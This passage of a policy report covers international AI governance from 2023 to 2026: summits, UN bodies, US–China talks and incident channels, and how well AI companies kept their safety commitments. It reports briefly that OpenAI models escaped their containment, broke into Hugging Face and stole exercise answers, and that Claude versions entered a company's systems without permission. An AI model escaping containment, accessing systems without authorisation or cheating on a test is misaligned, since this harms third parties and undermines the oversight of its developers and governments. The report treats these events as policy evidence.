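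Britain has kept its AI Security Institute closer to the centre of government. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), said the institute had more than a hundred technical staff. Narayan compared it with the factory inspectorate of 1833, which Parliament created because earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. The factory inspectors had a law to enforce, but no law obliges AI developers to let the institute's experts in.

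The prime minister does listen to the institute. Drawing on its advice, Andy Burnham warned on 30 November 2026 that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement. He also asked the institute to publish its briefing letter to him, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026). In 2023 a prime minister had to rely mainly on AI companies to learn what their frontier models could do. If Bletchley helped to make the institute permanent, the institute's advice may be the summit's most useful effect on British policy, though a recent cyberattack on the benefits department had also made ministers more receptive.

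### The UN's scientists and its dialogue

The summits left many countries feeling that others were deciding for them. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, created a scientific panel of 40 members from all regions and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting open to all 193 member states, companies, academics and civil society. The United States objected from the start. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* reports that the United States spoke against the plan in the Security Council the day before the launch in September 2025.

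The panel, led by Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, published its first report in July 2026. It found that the United States holds about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control the agents lagged behind. Bengio and Ressa chose not to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

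Their caution makes the report easier for rival governments to accept but also easier to ignore, because the panel gave no advice that a government could be checked against. The separation is also hard to maintain. Less than three months later, Bengio called for licences and international agreements in the Security Council, and news reports introduced him as the panel's co-chair.

The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative warned against a race to the bottom. Officials and experts discussed the meeting later that month under the Chatham House Rule. Tanner and colleagues report that several saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to influence AI governance, while others found it abstract.

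The Dialogue's mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The scientists on the panel that is supposed to inform it serve for three years, so the panel will outlast the Dialogue unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue's mandate.

### China's organisation and America's coalition

China is building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later at a conference in the city. No major Western democracy joined. According to Roytburg, China pitches the organization to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate.

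The organisation is too new to have a record. If it gives its members models, training and computing power, it could change what they do faster than a declaration could, but it could also make them dependent on Chinese suppliers. Nothing its founders have published commits China to restraining its own developers.

The United States says it rejects global governance, but it organises other governments too. Its Pax Silica initiative, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals for AI, had 24 signatories after a summit in Washington in June 2026. The US and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach. A country can belong to several of these groups at once because each requires little that would conflict with the others.

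### The Security Council session

Discussion returned to safety after a series of accidents. France, which held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September 2026, called a meeting for the 23rd. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained why in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models had bypassed the protections meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and stole the answers to the exercise they were working on. Versions of Anthropic's Claude had also entered a company's systems without permission. Barrot added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident.

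The French government played down fears about AI at the Paris summit, but 19 months later it asked the Security Council to treat AI as a threat to peace. The break-ins explain this change, not the New Delhi summit held in between.

Anthropic's Jack Clark had already briefed the Council in July 2023, at its first meeting on AI. This time the chief executives spoke, Sam Altman in person and the other two by video, and they made more specific requests. The table draws on Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and, for the licences, on Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026).

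| Speaker | What he asked for |
|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, UN scientific panel | Licences for frontier AI; a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one; agreements to promote systems that are safe by design |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Common standards for measuring abilities and risks; fast incident reports; secure channels for warning governments and operators of vital services |
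| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons; ways for states to verify commitments; common tests and an alert system for serious incidents |
| Clément Delangue, Hugging Face | Compulsory sharing of full records of what AI agents do; wider use of open-source models |

All four wanted better reporting of incidents, but they disagreed about who should hold the technology. Delangue, whose company was the victim of the July attack, told the Council that his staff had tried to get help from closed American models but were blocked by the safeguards. The staff used an open Chinese model to defend the company instead. He thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control powerful AI.

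Each executive's proposals also suited his business. Hugging Face depends on open models, and extensive testing and verification, as Roytburg notes, is easiest for a few rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. That doesn't make the proposals wrong. Altman also said, less conveniently for OpenAI, that it had slowed its own development before and would do so again. He told the Council that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

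Governments' responses largely matched their earlier policies. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said worries about control were no reason to pause development or "to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, 2026). The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that America rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the executives were admitting that the world could not leave safety to them, and offered to seek a single set of global standards through the G20.

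China's ambassador called for cooperation and for equal attention to development and security, according to Shang and Tan's (2026) Chinese-language Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, and wanted any dialogue to remain between governments and proceed by consensus. Pakistan, a founding member of the Chinese-led organisation, warned that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology.

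The United States and Russia can each veto a Council resolution, so one that created binding global controls could not have passed. Barrot, the foreign minister who convened the session, described it as the first stage of an effort at regulation that would take time but was irreversible, though as its convener he would naturally hope so. The session did put the companies' requests and the American refusal on the public record in front of the same audience.

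That same week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed to China that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. This closely resembles what Altman and Amodei wanted, but Bessent had discussed it with the Chinese before Altman and Amodei spoke, so they did not give him the idea. The proposal suggests that the United States objects more to a worldwide authority than to AI rules shared with another country.

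### What a compliance score can prove

For decades, the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto has measured whether governments keep the promises they make at summits of the G7, a club of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part. A summit can produce several hundred commitments. The researchers select around twenty and score what every member did about each one before the next summit.

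A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. If five of eight members comply fully with a promise, two comply partly and one fails, the total is 5 − 1 = 4 and the average is +0.5. The group converts this to a percentage by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 75%. Real summits usually score about 75% or somewhat higher.

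A result of 75% is less impressive than it sounds, because a member that only ever complied partly would score 50% on this scale. More important, governments write their own promises and tend to promise what they already intend to do. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply with treaties at high rates because the treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway.

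If the Bletchley signatories had promised to set up safety institutes within a year, Britain and the United States would both have scored +1, even though both had announced their institutes by the time the summit opened. Such scores could therefore be misleading. Researchers would learn more about the summit's effect from countries that acted later, such as Canada and South Korea.

Scores also leave out promises that governments quietly drop. At Évian in June 2026, the G7 leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies and committed to protect children from harmful chatbots and AI-generated abuse images. Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's 2023 code of conduct for AI developers, although ministers had updated its reporting system only a month before. Assessors who score the Évian promises will not record that omission. The thresholds that ministers promised in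 Seoul disappeared in the same way when the French changed the agenda.

### The summits planned for 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host the next one in 2028. The Swiss plan gives equal weight to prosperity and safe use, which restores some of the focus on safety that the Paris summit removed.

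Britain is seeking an agreement through the G20 instead. Burnham wants the group's leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on four points: people can control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and is kept from criminals. The AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. A minister told MPs that the full priorities would follow that meeting (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

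The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, and it works by consensus. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China. After September's session, that support looks easier to get for a shared definition of an incident than for independent checks on American developers.

The compact may delay a British law. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government intends to seek international agreement before it introduces dedicated AI legislation, even though some in Parliament want stronger oversight at home. Ministers reasonably argue that one country's rules can't contain a technology that crosses borders. But the voluntary standard that oil companies were writing in the 1990s also gave them a respectable reason for delay,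 and Britain could end 2027 without a compact or a law.

The government's draft guardrail for AI developers is less firm than its proposed law on cyber security. Under the guardrail, developers should be "quick to report incidents". The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with fines for those that don't comply.

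## Have talks between Americans and Chinese changed either government's policy?

The documents and dates suggest that unofficial talks between American and Chinese scientists and former officials have had some influence on how Chinese officials describe the dangers of AI, and much less on what either government does. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents, although the United States rejects a worldwide authority over AI. Participants in the unofficial talks had recommended measures similar to the warning channel since 2023.

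### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a Track 2 series that follows the Pugwash model, began with the discussion at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, that preceded the Bletchley summit. Four computer scientists convened that first meeting in October 2023: Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, now runs the series. Most participants are senior scientists, joined by specialists in law and policy and a few former officials. They talk in private for several days, and those who accept the closing text sign it as individuals.

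| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, outside audits, and at least a third of developers' AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Five red lines that no AI system should cross |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, incident reporting between national authorities, evidence of safety from developers, and independent research on verification |
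| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances before release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and research on systems that are safe by design |

The Beijing text is the most specific. Its signatories wanted no AI system to copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously harmful cyberattacks by itself, or mislead its makers or regulators about whether it might do any of these. OpenAI's models came close to the line on cyberattacks when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but nobody had the job of deciding whether they had crossed it, and no government had agreed to a penalty.

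### Think tanks, companies and the Singapore Consensus

An older dialogue deals with military uses of AI. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began it in 2019, under John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. The group has met many times and compiled a glossary so each side knows what the other means. Brookings was still working on the subject after official talks resumed. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports on a discussion there that October.

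Developers have also taken part in unofficial talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had sent people to confidential meetings with Chinese experts in Geneva the year before.

In April 2025 Singapore's government brought together about 100 researchers from 11 countries, including staff of the leading American developers and scholars from Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing the risks of an AI system, building one that behaves as intended, and monitoring and controlling it after release. They looked for topics on which rivals could cooperate without giving away an advantage, much as competing aircraft makers share safety information.

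This text sets no limits on anyone's AI, so it is less demanding than the red lines and was easier for company researchers to support. The lack of limits also makes any effect hard to detect, because a government that funds research on monitoring may have wanted to do so anyway.

### Traces in Chinese and American policy

China's official texts contain the most plausible signs that these meetings influenced policy. In September 2024, six months after the scientists met in Beijing, the country's cybersecurity standards committee published a safety framework that lists self-replication and power-seeking among AI's possible future dangers. Two of the red lines from the Beijing meeting cover the same behaviour. In April 2025, seven months after the Venice signatories asked states to prepare for emergencies, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China needed early-warning and emergency-response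 systems for AI.

Some of the Chinese participants also had access to the leadership. Xi sent Yao a public letter in June 2024 praising his teaching and research. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua policy scholar who has taken part in the dialogues, chairs a national committee of experts on AI governance.

But the participants may not have learned these ideas from each other. Chinese researchers read the same English-language papers on self-replicating AI as their Western colleagues, and China had signed the Bletchley Declaration four months before the Beijing meeting. Some of the shared wording is also older than the talks. Xue's committee put the phrase "under human control" in its ethical norms for AI in September 2021. Roytburg noticed that when Xi used the phrase in Washington in September 2026, he nearly repeated what speakers had told the Security Council the day before. Xi used it again when he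 met Trump in November, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026). A Chinese adviser probably brought this idea to the dialogues rather than learning it there.

China also had a registration system before the Ditchley signatories asked for one. Since August 2023 it had required providers of public chatbots to file details of their algorithms and assess their security, mainly to control the chatbots' output.

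None of these Chinese texts sets a point at which a developer must stop. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee resolved to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in a translation quoted in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). This resolution carried more authority than anything in the framework, but it did not specify what the systems would require.

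Influence on Washington is harder to find. Biden signed his order on safety tests the day before the Ditchley statement came out, so the statement can't have prompted it. Many of the best-known Western participants are not American. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton work in Canada, and Russell is British, though he teaches in California. The series therefore seems to share a weakness that Cuhadar found in some Israeli–Palestinian talks, where ideas reached only one side's decision-makers.

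### Geneva and the nuclear statement

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Their delegations met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Technology specialists from the White House and the State Department led the American side and wanted to discuss the technical risks of advanced AI. The Chinese side also had expertise, since it included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. But its leader, Yang Tao, was a diplomat who ran the foreign ministry's department for North America and worked mainly on relations with the United States.

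Beijing's account of the meeting included a protest against American restrictions on Chinese AI, chiefly the export controls on advanced chips, while Washington's included a complaint about Chinese misuse of the technology. The American delegates had not come to negotiate over chips, and the Chinese delegates had little reason to discuss shared safety with a government trying to hold back their industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for a second session.

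Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), an article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva talks for this agreement. The talks may have helped, but the American government had adopted the same rule for its own forces in 2022 and had been urging China and Russia to follow, so the Lima statement did not change American policy. China had not said this jointly with the United States before, although there is no public evidence that it had planned to let a machine decide.

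The statement would also allow an AI system to analyse radar signals or recommend a target, as long as a person made the final choice. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at the Tsinghua centre that runs the dialogue with Brookings, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines for its use and to bring in Britain, France and Russia.

### What each government reported

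Direct talks on AI risk then stopped for two years. Trump and Xi agreed to resume them in Beijing in May 2026. The table compares the two governments' accounts of each step since Geneva.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Coming talks on "AI protocols", to keep powerful models from non-state actors | An intergovernmental dialogue, with no agenda given |
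| New York, September 2026 | A proposal to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security | A first AI dialogue within the trade consultations |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, with the next exchange by November, and a channel for incidents | A dialogue, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Xi's call to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control |

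After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took about eighteen weeks to begin. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led their governments' sides in a discussion of AI in New York in September, according to China Central Television. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. The people who negotiate tariffs were now also negotiating about AI risk. They had more authority than the delegates in Geneva, but also more reasons to make concessions on one subject in return for gains on another.

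Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the notification scheme on 20 September, that chip controls were not discussed, and that Beijing had not said whether it would accept. Four days later, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same. The next day, the White House announced the dialogue and the channel.

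The two governments published nearly identical texts, as the quotations in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show, but they differ over what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed on Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), yet the Chinese text still refers to AI. The difference is minor, but it is a reason for caution when only one government reports an agreement.

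After returning from the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as calling this "very important". Reports by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, mention no such agreement. According to its *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi spoke only in general terms about security risks and human control. Bessent's version also covers only "major" military operations, so it might not apply to a single drone strike.

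### Did the November session take place?

On 10 November, Bessent said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters that there had been conversations "at a technical level" but that he had nothing to announce, and he called the matter a work in progress, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

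It is unclear whether a formal session followed. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Chinese business magazine Caixin still described the next dialogue as due that month. The Americans had promised an exchange "by" November, so they might count the technical conversations that Rubio mentioned. In the Chinese text, the exchange was due "in" November, which is harder to satisfy with talks held before 10 November. By late November, neither side had reported any result from the dialogue beyond those announced in September.

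In the Caixin commentary, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent's plan to compare tests would be a start. But comparing tests does not oblige anyone to run them, and developers in the United States can still choose whether to give the government access to new models.

### What a warning channel could do

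The idea of a channel for AI incidents had existed for some time. The Ditchley signatories asked governments to track AI incidents, and the Venice signatories wanted national authorities to report them to each other. In May 2026 Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Tsinghua centre, proposed a way for Washington and Beijing to communicate about incidents, because one side might mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai made a similar proposal two days later.

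Four months after that, the American government proposed the scheme itself. Xiao's centre has a long relationship with Brookings, so the idea could have reached Washington that way. The break-ins of July 2026 are a simpler explanation. They showed officials that a model could attack outside systems without orders, and officials could see without scholars' help that such an attack might one day hit China. The unofficial talks may still have made it easier for Beijing to accept the proposal within a week, since Chinese experts had already argued for it in public.

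Whether either government would use the channel depends on how much harm a warning would do to its own interests. Suppose an American model escapes and starts attacking computers in China. If Washington says nothing, there might be a 10% chance that Beijing thinks the attack is deliberate and retaliates. If retaliation would do the United States 100 arbitrary units of harm, the expected harm from silence is 10. A warning might cut the chance of retaliation to 2%, and the expected harm to 2, but it would also reveal something about the model's abilities. If that revelation does 3 units of harm, the total is 5, so Washington should send the warning.

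Now suppose the model breaks only into American computers. China has nothing to misread, so the United States loses almost nothing by staying silent and still loses 3 by giving a warning. Two governments that follow their own interests would therefore report attacks that cross the border and keep quiet about the rest. The Hugging Face break-in, in which one American company's models attacked another company, might never have been reported through the channel. Yet safety researchers in both countries would most like to study near misses like that one.

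A warning also has to be believable. A government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose would have reason to call it an accident, so Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies here too. The caller would need to add something the other side could use immediately, such as the addresses the model is operating from or a way to block it.

Neither government's published text defines an incident. In February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking". A line that carries routine notices every month is more likely to work in an emergency than one that officials have never tried.

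### What the two countries' documents have in common

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for subjects on which such a habit might begin. In April 2024 they collected 44 documents, most from 2023 or later, including laws, government policies, company white papers and the papers that developers publish with new models. Researchers fluent in both languages read each document line by line, marked every passage about a risk of AI or a way of governing it, and sorted the passages using an adapted version of a Georgetown University classification.

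Two researchers then separately judged whether the countries' positions on each type of risk and each approach to governance overlapped strongly, moderately or weakly, and settled their disagreements by discussion. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side says to its own people, who are harder to please with diplomatic phrases.

The overlap was at least moderate for every major type of risk except privacy. Both countries' documents express concern about unreliable systems and about users who can't tell how a system works. On governance, the researchers found that documents from both countries support consulting many groups in society and using AI itself to improve safety.

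These findings make it hard to argue that the two countries have nothing to talk about. They are weaker evidence of what the governments would agree to do. The sample has about twice as many Chinese documents as American ones, and the only American companies in it are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The researchers did not calculate how often the two judges agreed before they talked. They also finished before Trump cancelled Biden's AI order, one of the most important American documents in the set. The study's first author works for the Safe AI Forum, which has an interest in showing that dialogue is promising.

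Transparency for users ranked near the top in the study, but the two countries' leaders have since talked about nuclear weapons, terrorists and incidents that threaten national security. In these areas, one side's mistake could hurt the other. A confusing chatbot in China doesn't harm Americans, so the governments have little to negotiate about on transparency, even if they agree.

### Chips, secrets and follow-through

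Sceptics in Washington suspect that Beijing wants talks on AI safety mainly to get better chips. They have some evidence. China brought up the chip restrictions in Geneva, and Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's top requests when he came to Washington. China has linked talks to other disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended discussions on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

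So far, however, the concessions have not followed the talks. In December 2025, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, although the two governments had held no dialogue on AI risk for a year and a half. On 16 November 2026, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip that China could buy with a licence. The new restrictions came amid a spying scandal connected with Nvidia, so they don't prove that American negotiators would always resist pressure. The next chance for a bargain is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to discuss their tariff truce at the G20 in Miami.

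Chinese experts suspect the opposite, that Washington will use safety to restrict Chinese technology. Cai wrote that China would not accept being drawn into rules "defined unilaterally by the US", and that AI security should not become an excuse for controls on open-source models, cloud services or the movement of scientists. The November chip measures probably did little to reassure her. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that analysts think the new curbs could strain the improved relationship.

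Another worry is espionage. Chinese participants in unofficial talks brief their government, as Soviet delegates to Pugwash did. That is the purpose of such talks, but a frank discussion of how an American developer tests its models might also help a Chinese competitor or hacker. The risk depends on the subject. Two laboratories can explain how they check whether a model would help an amateur make a pathogen without showing each other the questions they use. Details of how a model got out of a sealed computer system are more dangerous to share, because they reveal the system's weaknesses. An incident channel would require sharing some details of that kind.

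There is more evidence for the objection that agencies can't follow through. The statements by Rubio and Bessent on 10 November suggest that the State Department and the Treasury had different ideas of how far the talks had got. The Treasury has a part in the June 2026 scheme for early access to new models, but most of the American government's experience in testing models is at CAISI, whose role in the scheme is uncertain. In China, the vice premier in charge of trade leads the dialogue about AI, which other bodies regulate. Somebody in each capital must be able to answer the line at night, understand a technical warning and have the authority to pass it on, and neither government has said who that will be.

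A channel can start small, though. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and had it running about ten weeks later with teleprinters and a few operators. Rubio had nothing to announce less than seven weeks after the Washington summit, but that is too soon to call the plan a failure.

Competition is a deeper obstacle than staffing. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that both governments want to avoid a catastrophe but have also declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes strong joint action very difficult. Bessent also put competition first in November, when he said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A warning channel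 fits that policy because it does not require either country to slow down. An agreement on what developers must do before release would be harder to reach, since one country could lose its lead.

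## Have AI companies kept the promises made at such meetings?

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House about their most powerful AI models. Eight more companies made the same promises that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

The companies promised to test their models by attacking them, a practice called red-teaming, and to share what they learned about risks with governments and each other. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run. Other promises were to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label audio and images made by AI, publish reports on their models, study harms to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change. The companies said they would do all this until laws covered the same issues, but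 the White House assigned nobody to check that they did.

### Scoring the White House promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the eight promises into 30 indicators, each quoting the White House text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the quoted text described, and 0 otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on every indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

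One indicator measures whether a company's red-teaming covered every risk the White House had named: biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and other systems, self-copying, and social harms such as bias. Amazon had described tests for safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but the researchers found nothing on self-copying or tool use, so they gave it 0. They gave Anthropic 1, although their recorded reason mentions only national security, weapons, and trust and safety. The researchers note elsewhere that Anthropic had published tests of whether its model could copy itself, so it may have deserved the point, but the scorers clearly had to use judgement.

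The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives the average for each promise.

| Promise | Average | What lies behind the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and got the points automatically |
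| Publish reports on models | 64% | All 16 described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations |
| Study harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that their trust and safety teams had real authority |
| Share information about risks | 53% | All 16 had joined a suitable forum, but only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government |
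| Red-team models | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for covering every named risk |
| Use AI on major problems | 35% | No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward reports of flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored nothing |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored nothing |

The paper gives two averages for weight security because it counts Palantir as 0% in the abstract and 100% in the detailed scores. Weight security ranks last with either average.

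A company can score low without having broken its promises, because only the promise to publish reports required companies to publish anything, and a detailed account of how a company guards its weights could help someone steal them. A point also doesn't prove good conduct overall. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse material.

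The scores also can't show what the promises changed, because the researchers had no scores from before July 2023 and scored only companies that had signed. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the promises fitted the first group's existing business practices better. They recommend that companies report, six months after making such promises, what they have done to keep them.

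Public reporting may have worsened since the study. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' transparency about their models declined in 2025, after improving the year before.

### The frameworks promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 organisations made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, were easier to check because each signatory promised to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025. In it, the company would state which severe risks from its models it considered intolerable and how it would test for and reduce them. Each signatory also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations joined before the deadline.

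Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs in the days before the French summit. Elon Musk's xAI had only a draft by then, missed its own deadline that spring for a final version, and published one in August 2025. Two signatories, the French company Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had still not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). By then they were 16 months late. Mistral has also signed a European Union code that requires a framework, so it may have given regulators one that the public hasn't seen.

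The published frameworks differ on when a company must stop and who decides. The table shows them as of June 2026, based on the institute's comparison.

| Company | Rule on stopping | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May partly justify going ahead by comparing its risks with those of competitors | The chief executive; the board and an oversight trust must also approve if the comparison plays a major part |
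| OpenAI | Halts development at the "critical" level of ability until it has safeguards, but may adjust safeguards if others release risky models | Company leaders, who can overrule the internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | Releases a model only after judging the remaining risk acceptable | An "appropriate governance function", with no single body named |
| Meta | May require more tests or safeguards before approving a release | The chief AI officer |
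| xAI | May release a model if the expected benefits outweigh the risk shown by a test | Nobody named |

Most of the thresholds are qualitative, such as whether a model gives meaningful help to someone building a weapon, so an outsider would struggle to tell when a model had crossed one. xAI sets some numerical thresholds but leaves itself free to release a model that fails a test.

### Google and Gemini 2.5 Pro

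On 25 March 2025 Google let anyone use its new model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, without publishing anything about its safety tests. A Google executive said the company considered the release "experimental", according to a timeline by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development. Fortune (2025) reported two weeks later that Google had gone back on promises it made at the White House and in Seoul. Google published a short report in mid-April and a fuller account of its tests on 28 April.

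That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" (Nolan, 2025). A spokesperson told TIME that the company was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that outside testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute had checked the model. But Google confirmed that it had given the institute the model only after the public could use it.

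Google can argue that it technically kept its word. In 2023 it promised to publish reports on major new models but did not say how soon, and the Seoul text includes outside testing only "as appropriate". The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because a model that anyone can use for free can do the same harm whatever the company calls it. A report published a month later also can't help someone decide whether to use the model on the first day. The late testing is hardest to defend, since DeepMind was one of the three companies that had promised Britain early access in June 2023. A deadline for reports, even just "on the day of release", would have settled much of the argument.

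### The retreat from promises to pause

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

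Anthropic's change stood out most because its promise had been the clearest. Its 2023 policy committed it to stop training a model that passed certain levels of ability unless it had the matching safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced this commitment with a list of measures it would take whatever its competitors did, and a more demanding list it recommended to the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change.

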